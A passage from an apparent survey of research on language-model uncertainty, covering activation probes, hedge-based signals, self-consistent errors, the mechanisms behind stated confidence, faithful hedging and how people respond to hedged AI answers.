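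The probe's performance may partly reflect that some questions are harder than others, rather than information about the model itself. For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on only the text of the questions, without the model's activations. This classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models. On the other factual sets it did worse than the probe in every case but one, so the activations contained some information about the model that transferred better than the wording of the question.

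Other probe results need the same check. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, before generation, whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, but it is a crude measure of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared activations with more question features and found a smaller advantage. In these models, which run the same layers repeatedly, adding activations to token probabilities and question features raised the AUROC by only about 0.05.

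### Moving a probe to a new domain

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of internal feature on seven question sets, changing one design choice at a time. Simple linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat when the test and training questions came from the same set, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to reach most of the performance. On other sets, accuracy dropped clearly, and raw activations lost much of their advantage. Compressed features, such as the ten highest token probabilities or the spread of activations across layers, transferred better. More flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, perhaps because they had learned patterns specific to one dataset.

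A probe can also invert on a new kind of data, so that it ranks false statements above true ones. This has been shown for truth probes, which classify statements as true or false rather than predicting whether the model's own answer will be right. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements scored almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. When the statements contained "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama-3.3-70B, where a probe trained on an unusual form of lying scored above 0.95 on that form but about 0.28 on other kinds of truth. Training on all the domains together gave high scores on all of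 them. An inverted confidence probe is worse than a useless one, because a user who trusts it will tend to check the correct answers and accept the incorrect ones.

### Features of the trace

A trace offers a cheap signal to anyone who can see it. Its length is the simplest, on the idea that a model works longer on problems it finds hard. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count words instead. Let $h$ be the number of hedging phrases in the trace, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and $v$ the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

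$$HVR = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

The ratio is 2 for a trace with four hedges and one check, and 0.5 for a trace with four hedges and seven checks. It is 0 for any trace with no hedges, regardless of the number of checks. Because models differ in vocabulary, the software builds a phrase list for each model from 90 of its traces, which don't need to be graded. The full SELFDOUBT score puts the ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale, then subtracts the ratio from the confidence.

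They tested seven models on three multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. Mean AUROCs over the 21 combinations were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | 0.790 |
| Trace length with stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 |

SELFDOUBT beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations with about a tenth of the compute. Semantic entropy is easier to beat on multiple-choice questions, because option letters have no paraphrases for it to merge. SELFDOUBT's lead over trace length combined with stated confidence was not statistically significant.

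Traces without any hedges made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of their answers were correct, compared with about 80% overall. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 answers marked wrong and judged only 8 to be real errors, which would raise the figure to 99.4%. This correction could only raise the figure, because they didn't re-examine the 1,330 answers marked right. The share of unhedged traces ranged from 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which only 4 of 7 such answers were correct. For both models, the visible trace is the provider's summary, which may drop or add hedges. Nobody has tested whether the absence of hedges still predicts correct answers when a prompt or further training discourages words like "maybe".

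### A falsehood the model repeats

Agreement between sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues set such errors aside and aim only to catch answers that change with the random seed. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

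They then tested detectors on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. Averaging their eight AUROCs for each method gives:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
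| Same-set probe plus a second model's activations | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The score for semantic entropy is almost inevitable because the errors were selected for showing no variation. Correct answers do sometimes vary, so the errors look slightly more certain. Probes lose much less because they are trained on labels from an answer key. The method in the last row works because different models tend to have different misconceptions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

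Another remedy, from Zhang and colleagues, is to keep a record of a model's past answers, its stated confidence in each and whether it was right. For a new question, the method finds the 50 past cases most similar in both topic and stated confidence and calculates the share that were correct. It averages this share with a new confidence that the model states after reading the record. So if a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on problems it gets right six times in ten, the final estimate is lower. This is close to using the narrow reference class recommended in the previous section for the ferry's launch year. On reasoning, coding and image-based questions, the method matched or beat ten-sample self-consistency on AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons, though unlike self-consistency it had graded outcomes to learn from. It should help with kinds of questions the model often gets wrong, but a single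 misconception among questions the model normally answers well would be harder to catch.

### Several right answers and many claims

Ten sampled answers to the earlier request for a desert animal might include camel five times, fennec fox three times and scorpion twice. Semantic entropy is then 1.03 nats, higher than for the inconsistent ferry answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to distinguish spread across several correct answers from spread caused by missing knowledge. P(True) should handle this case better, because the model judges one proposed animal and the other animals needn't lower its score. A probe could too, if its training set included open questions like this one.

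A single score for a long answer covers many claims, some of which may be true and others false. Regenerating the whole text doesn't help much, since one biography may discuss the subject's family where another discusses their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into single claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three times. For each question, they compute the entropy over the three answers together with the original claim, then average over the claim's questions. With two questions per claim, a biography with ten claims needs 60 new answers.

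On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method that generates extra answers had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. Probes don't need the extra answers. Srey and colleagues trained probes on short questions and applied them to claims in texts about 500 people, places, works and events. On average the probes were competitive with methods that took five samples, but results were modest, and close to chance for some combinations of feature and subject.

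### A trace that has already settled the answer

Reasoning models create a different difficulty for token probabilities. Suppose a model writes a trace about the ferry that ends "so the launch was in 1974". The probability of "1974" as the next answer token is now close to 1, because the model only has to copy it. Let $r$ be the trace, $x$ the question and $a$ the answer:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x)$$

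If 60% of traces lead to 1974, 30% to 1976 and 10% to 1971, the model's overall probability for 1974 is about 0.6. But whichever trace it writes, the answer token will have a probability near 1. The uncertainty is in which trace the model writes, so the answer token's probability doesn't reflect it. Srey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues in which reasoning raised models' answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions even when the answers were wrong.

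Resampling the answer after the same trace would produce the same year ten times. The software has to resample the trace as well, so measuring agreement takes a lot of compute. Even then, agreement may be less informative than in ordinary models. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning at matched token budgets, agreement was markedly worse at separating correct from incorrect answers with long reasoning, while stated confidence still separated them well. A long trace can raise and reject several candidate answers, so some doubt that would have shown up as disagreement between samples may stay inside a single trace.

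## What a model's stated confidence measures

A model asked how sure it is that the shipyard launched the *Marta Lind* in 1974 may reply "70%". Readers usually take this as the model's estimate of its chance of being correct. That interpretation assumes that the network forms an internal estimate, that the estimate is of correctness, and that the written number reflects it. Each assumption could fail on its own. The model might write "70%" because that figure is common in similar text, or it might report an internal state that is less related to correctness than the wording suggests.

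### Asking for a number

In 2023 the main question was whether asking a model for its confidence worked at all. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried several prompts on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2. With the simplest prompt, the model gave an answer and a probability in one reply. With another, it gave four guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers kept the most likely one. For comparison, they measured self-consistency over ten samples. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.256 with self-consistency, 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four.

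The improvement was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the answers were when the least confident ones were dropped, and that score barely moved (0.752, 0.744 and 0.763). Asking for four guesses changed the size of the stated confidences much more than their order. Having the model reason step by step before answering didn't improve calibration. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, first released in 2023) evaluated similar prompts, and later papers cite it for the difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probabilities.

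*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base networks, using ten confidence bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

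Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model exploring alternatives and backtracking. Calibration got worse when they removed these from the traces. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. This fits the four-guess result, since both methods make the model consider rival answers before it gives a confidence score.

Some small models hardly vary their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the activations for the same questions predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, so the models had information about correctness that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

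### When the estimate forms

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the internal estimate directly. They compared two hypotheses about when the network evaluates its answer. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, it does so only when the prompt asks for a rating. Under cached retrieval, it does so as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves the stored result later.

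Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a list of ten confidence categories, and ended with "Confidence:". It told the model not to reason first. A network of this kind reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If changing those activations changes the rating, some of the evaluation must already have happened. Kumaran and colleagues intervened in five ways:

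- Steering: They took the average difference in activations between answers rated "Almost certain" and "No chance", and added or subtracted it at a single token. At the line break this raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the final colon, from which the network produces the rating, the effect peaked in layers 30–35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
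- Patching: They hid the answer by replacing its tokens' input values with averages, which sent confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the line break, at layer 25 only, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none.
- Noising: They replaced the activation at the line break with an average over high-rated and low-rated answers. This partly disrupted the ratings.
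- Swapping: They moved the line-break activation from a low-rated answer into a run with a high-rated answer to another question, and the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between similarly rated answers, and they peaked at layer 26.
- Attention blocking: Attention is the mechanism by which one token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit, blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking a control token did.

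The timing also fits cached retrieval. Blocking the line break's access to the answer had the most effect in layers 22–28, and blocking the colon's access to the line break had the most effect later, in layers 30–36. Information about confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

Information can also reach the colon by other routes. With the long prompt, blocking the colon's direct access to the line break had no effect, probably because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but don't claim it is the only one.

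In these experiments, the model read an answer from an earlier run, which limits the claim that it evaluates an answer automatically while generating it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading and generating give identical activations, but this is true only if all the preceding text is identical too, and here it wasn't. The prompt that originally produced the answers had the confidence instructions at the start, and the rating prompt had them at the end. The experiments therefore show that an evaluation forms before the model reads the instructions to rate its confidence. The same probably happens in ordinary answering, but the main experiments didn't test that directly.

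The pattern also appeared in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. With the ten categories, Qwen had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65, so small models' stated confidence doesn't always cluster at the top of the scale. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model whose trace stayed in the prompt, patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but adding noise there had no effect, probably because the network could use similar information from the end of the trace.

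### More than token probabilities

Neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of confidence. In the first-order account, confidence is read from the same evidence that produced the choice. In the second-order account, it comes from a separate evaluation of the choice, which may use other information. Only a second-order system can give an answer and then detect that it is probably wrong.

The first-order account predicts that a language model's stated confidence follows the probabilities of its answer's tokens. In Gemma, six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching or noising activations at the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token, did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues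 conclude that stated confidence reflects a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

But the 38% is variance in the rating, and that variance may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Whatever else goes into the rating did not make it a better guide to correctness than average token probability, which separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (AUROC 0.75, against 0.71 for stated confidence).

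### Correctness and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that a confidence rating mainly reflects commit-readiness, the model's disposition to stand behind its answer. In the experiment's first phase, the model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate call. In the second, it sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The first phase doesn't mention this choice.

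Kumaran then compared how well confidence predicts two things, using the difference

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The abstention AUROC compares answers the model kept with answers it withheld, instead of right answers with wrong ones. A positive $\Delta$ means that confidence predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The comparison signal was the token probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. Four models without reasoning traces gave these values of $\Delta$ on multiple-choice questions:

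| Questions | Model | Stated category | Stated number, 0–100 | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
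| | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The difference is positive for stated categories in every row. For token probabilities, it is close to zero in every row except those for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. We can learn little from Gemma 4's stated numbers on MMLU-Pro, since over 98% of them were 100.

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's stated confidence ratings separated the answers it later kept from those it withheld with an AUROC of 0.84, but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.61. Token probabilities were better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.74. Across the eight rows, the stated ratings added very little information about correctness beyond what token probabilities already provided.

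The wording of the second phase affected how often models abstained. The standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Removing this warning lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. The differences for stated confidence were still positive in nearly every case.

### A truth estimate with a threshold

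A positive $\Delta$ doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, nine of them right, and ten at 50%, five of them right. If it keeps all the 90% answers and withholds all the 50% answers, its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.74, because one of the 90% answers is wrong and five of the 50% answers are right. So $\Delta$ is 0.26, as large as the largest value in the table, even though the confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness on these twenty answers.

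Kumaran tries to solve this problem by subtraction. For each model and question set, a linear regression predicts stated confidence from token probability, a stand-in for evidence about correctness. Kumaran then analyses only the residual, the part of stated confidence that the regression doesn't predict. For stated categories, the median AUROC of the residual was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When Kumaran reversed the subtraction, the residual of token probability still predicted both outcomes, with a median AUROC of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

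According to Kumaran, if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and would predict neither whether an answer is correct nor whether the model withholds it. This holds only if the noise doesn't affect the decision, for instance because it arises when the model writes the number. If the model acts on the noisy estimate itself, the noise predicts the decision but not correctness. For example, a random error might raise the estimate for one of two equally well-supported answers and lower it for the other, so that the model keeps the first and withholds the second.

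To put the same point in symbols, suppose confidence is $c = t + e$, where $t$ is evidence about correctness and $e$ is independent error, and the model abstains when $c$ falls below a threshold. Subtracting $t$ leaves $e$. If $t$ and $e$ are normally distributed with equal variance and the model withholds half its answers, $e$ predicts abstention with an AUROC of 5/6 (about 0.83) but predicts correctness only at chance (0.5). Applying a threshold to a noisy truth estimate can therefore produce the pattern that Kumaran takes as evidence against this mechanism.

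Some results don't fit this rival explanation well. With Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the residual had an AUROC of 0.41 for correctness, where pure noise would give 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher residuals. The regression removes only a linear relationship between the two signals, so a curved one might produce this, but stated confidence could also be responding to something misleading. The strength of the effect also varies between models. For stated categories on SimpleQA, about 90% of Gemma 4's ability to predict abstention remained after the subtraction, compared with only 17% of GPT-4o's.

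The subtraction shows that stated confidence shares something with the later decision that token probabilities don't capture, and that this shared part doesn't reliably help identify correct answers. It doesn't settle whether to call that part a readiness to commit or an error in the model's estimate of correctness. Either way, it doesn't reliably help a user decide whether to trust an answer.

### Activations and steering in Gemma 4

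Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes' directions in the activations were almost perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate.

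Some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is unsurprising, because the decision comes from the same network as the activations, while correctness also depends on facts the network may not have learned. Even if a model always acted on its best estimate of the truth, its decisions would probably be easier to predict than the truth.

The steering test checks whether these activations affect the decision. Kumaran computed one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Adding the stated-confidence direction toward low confidence, at the point where Gemma 4 chooses whether to abstain, made it abstain more often. Adding it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. The token-probability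 direction also changed the abstention rate.

This is evidence that a state linked to stated confidence can influence abstention. It doesn't show that the written rating causes the decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does. The state could still be a noisy truth estimate, because steering such an estimate should also change abstention. The test covered one model and 200 questions. Kumaran didn't repeat it in Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly in that model.

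### Stated confidence after a reasoning trace

Most of this evidence comes from short answers without a reasoning trace, but the result also largely held in tests of models that reason first. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode on four question sets, keeping the trace in the prompt for both the confidence rating and the decision to answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of +0.16. One set, Humanity's Last Exam, required free-form answers, so the effect isn't confined to multiple choice.

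The median difference was about as large as for the models without traces (+0.13). Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models are better calibrated, but this doesn't imply that the models' ratings are less tied to commitment. A model can become better calibrated while its confidence still predicts its own decisions better than it predicts the facts.

The residual analysis is weaker here because it uses token probabilities to measure evidence, and these carry little information once the trace has settled the answer. Kumaran therefore read most of the probabilities from a point 95% of the way through the trace. Even so, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. With a reasoning model, the stated number may be the best signal from a single run, even if it partly reflects the model's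 readiness to commit. Training can tie the number more closely to correctness, but someone who uses an existing model through an API has to compare its ratings with known outcomes to learn how reliable they are.

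## Hedged language and whether it matches the model's own uncertainty

Most answers give no numerical confidence and express any doubt in words, as in "I think the shipyard launched the *Marta Lind* in 1974". There are two standards for judging a hedge in an answer. Linguistic calibration requires the hedge to match the chance that the answer is correct. Faithful uncertainty requires it to match how often the model gives conflicting answers when asked the same question again.

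An answer's wording can be faithful to the model's own uncertainty without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose the true launch year is 1976, but the model learned 1974 from an error copied across many websites. If it answers 1974 every time without hedging, the wording is faithful because the answer never varies. But if three in ten of the launch years it states this way are wrong, the wording is badly calibrated. Adding "probably" to all of them would fix the calibration but make the wording unfaithful.

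Conversely, a model can be calibrated even when its hedges don't match its own uncertainty. For example, a model might give the same answer on every run for ten questions and be right each time, while on another ten its answers change from run to run and it gets two right. If it prefixes all twenty answers with a phrase that readers take to mean 60%, it is calibrated, because 12 of 20 are correct. But the phrase understates the model's certainty on the first ten questions and overstates it on the rest.

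### Decisiveness, intrinsic confidence and cMFG

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the second standard into a score. A claim's decisiveness, $d$, is the probability a reader would assign it from the response alone. Its intrinsic confidence, $c$, is the share of fresh answers to the same question that don't contradict it. They sampled 20 fresh answers for each question and used a language model to judge both quantities. "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't contradict each other, so this measure avoids the error that occurred with semantic entropy on the BSkyB question.

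For a response with $n$ claims,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i - c_i|$$

Take a response with three claims about the ferry:

| Claim | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The *Marta Lind* is a car ferry." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "The shipyard launched her in 1974." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "She may carry 400 passengers." | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The average gap is 0.3, so faithfulness is 0.7. The second claim needed a hedge and the third didn't. The score doesn't depend on whether the ship really carries 400 passengers.

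Averaging this score over many questions would favour models that are rarely unsure, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its mean intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each bin, then average the bins with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). Perfect alignment scores 1, and they give 0.5 as the baseline for hedging unrelated to confidence.

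The 0.5 baseline is correct for a model that never hedges and for one that chooses at random between flat assertion and total disclaimer, but not for all uninformative hedging. If confidence is spread evenly, a model that attaches "possibly" to everything, with a decisiveness of 0.5, is off by 0.25 on average. It therefore scores 0.75 even though its hedging doesn't track its confidence. A constant hedge earns no credit under a rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which *MetaFaith* (2025) reports alongside cMFG.

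Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions and scored how well the wording of each answer matched the model's uncertainty. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking for hedges where the model was uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on questions about obscure people and works, but adding worked examples to that prompt lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4 reached 0.63 with worked examples. Every other combination of model, prompt and question set scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Prompting produced hedges, but often on answers the model was sure of.

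### The argument for faithful hedging

These models are old now, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, still give 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical cMFG of leading models, which is below the score for saying "possibly" every time. By metacognition they mean being aware of one's own uncertainty and acting on it. Their argument concerns factual questions that a model answers without tools:

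1. Models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling which facts they lack.
2. They may be unable to separate their right answers from their wrong ones sharply. On realistic factual questions, published AUROCs cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.
3. A model that avoids errors by abstaining must therefore withhold many correct answers. In a simulation with calibrated confidence, an AUROC of 0.71 and 25% of answers wrong, cutting the wrong answers to 5% meant losing 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%.
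4. What damages trust is a confident error. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis that the user can check.
5. Matching words to intrinsic confidence requires no knowledge of the outside world, because both sides of the match are inside the model.

They conclude that developers should keep adding knowledge and also train models to express whatever uncertainty remains. An agent (a model that uses tools on its own) could also use awareness of its uncertainty to decide when to search and how much to trust what it finds.

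The third premise is, if anything, understated, because the 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model declines. About one in eight of the answers it does give is wrong.

Critics could dispute the second premise by saying that the network does represent the truth and that researchers need better probes to read it. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that this objection assumes a single representation of truth that covers every obscure fact. They doubt that one exists because truth probes generalise poorly.

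I find the fourth premise the weakest. A hedge based on intrinsic confidence can pick out errors only as well as that confidence does, so the same AUROC that makes abstention withhold many correct answers also limits hedging. If a user can't tolerate errors and ignores every answer hedged beyond some point, they discard the same answers that an abstaining model would have withheld. Hedging can still be an improvement, since it gives a doubtful answer to readers who are able to check it and lets different readers set different thresholds.

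Faithful hedging also doesn't help when a model consistently gives the same false answer. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this limitation and call such errors "honest mistakes", to be addressed by adding knowledge to models. But Tan and colleagues found that these self-consistent errors did not become rarer as models grew, so making models larger may not be enough to remove them.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

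The fifth premise has direct experimental support. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built training data from a model's own answers, without an answer key. They call the method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Applied to the ferry's launch year, it goes like this:

1. Sample ten answers from the model. Suppose six say 1974, three say 1976 and one says 1971.
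2. Estimate the confidence of each answer as the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This gives 5/9 (0.56) for 1974, 2/9 (0.22) for 1976 and 0 for 1971.
3. Map each number to a phrase, using a table based on research into how people interpret such phrases. Here 0.56 becomes "likely", 0.22 "unlikely" and 0 "impossible".
4. Rewrite each answer. A second model works the phrase into the sentence ("It is likely that the shipyard launched her in 1974"), or software appends a stock sentence such as "It is likely."
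5. Fine-tune the original model on all ten rewritten answers. Keeping all ten preserves its mix of answers while teaching it to hedge each one without further sampling.

They tried this on three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, training on 5,654 questions about obscure people and works. On new, similar questions, cMFG rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 with hedging phrases worked into the sentence, and to 0.59–0.73 with the phrases appended. Prompting the original models to hedge gave 0.55–0.59. The largest model did almost as well on two other question sets (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the set.

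Always saying "possibly" scores about 0.75, so these gains may not mean that the models' hedges track their confidence. Eikema and colleagues list how often the largest model used each phrase. Assigning those phrases at random, at the same frequencies, would score about 0.63 if each phrase's decisiveness is taken as the midpoint of its range. The model scored 0.78, so its hedges do track its confidence.

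The same model, though, worded 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible", the lowest phrases in the table. Calling an answer impossible is too strong a denial when the reason is that nine other samples gave different answers. If the ferry's true launch year were 1971, the procedure above would train the model to call the truth impossible. This doesn't lower the accuracy figures, which only measure whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the text. "I don't know" would serve the user better when the model would hardly ever repeat an answer.

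### Calibration judged by readers' forecasts

A phrase table also doesn't account for differences between readers, who give a range of probabilities for the same phrase, as in the survey that Yona and colleagues used to check their decisiveness scores. If "probably" means 60% to one reader and 85% to another, a model can't use the word faithfully for both.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define linguistic calibration by the forecasts a reader makes after reading the model's text. The reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. This definition also works for a long text with many claims, where no single confidence score would fit.

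One study trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on a topic, and a stronger model summarised them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught the model to report how consistently it made each claim, which is what faithful hedging requires. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reader made a forecast from the model's paragraph and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This reward encourages the model to match its stated confidence to how likely its claims are to be correct. After the first stage, the model would state a falsehood without a hedge if it always repeated it. After the second, it should hedge that falsehood if it can learn to recognise errors of that kind.

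Readers of the resulting text made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of text from versions trained only to be factual, and were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The second stage improved both calibration and accuracy over the first. However, Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. A doctor reading a model's clinical note wouldn't do that, so her forecasts could be miscalibrated even if the note's wording was sound.

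### What people accept when a model hedges

A hedge should make people warier of wrong answers in particular, but it can make them more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model chooses and places it. The 210 participants took the person's role and said whether they would accept each move or step in. Only one comparison group could see the board. The model had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

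Each participant saw one version of the model's messages:

| Version | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| Description, plus hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

For the third version, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% (p = 0.014 after correction for multiple tests). No deployed system could do this, because it would have to know which moves were wrong.

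A system could use the fourth version. The model had assigned probabilities to the 24 pieces in a separate call, and a hedge appeared whenever their entropy passed a threshold. Acceptance of the wrong moves this version hedged fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.22). Acceptance of the correct moves it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of the wrong moves it failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%.

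That last rise, from 56% to 62%, may well be noise. If it were real, it would be worrying, since it would suggest that people take a missing hedge as a sign of safety. But Poelitz and colleagues report no separate test of it, and say that none of the differences between the second and fourth versions in this analysis were significant. In the third version, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%, although a missing hedge should have been just as reassuring there.

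The self-generated hedges were also close to random. They fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% were on errors, compared with an error rate of about 64% across all moves. On the moves used in the study, the model's stated probability for its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.5. The experiment therefore shows what happens when hedges carry almost no information, but provides little evidence about how people would respond if the model's uncertainty tracked its mistakes. Participants also only reported what they would do.

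Participants rated the interaction smoothest with the original messages (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 when hedges appeared only on wrong moves), even though they accepted most of the errors in that condition. A developer who trains a model on user ratings could easily remove the useful hedges unintentionally.

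## Training models to state calibrated confidence

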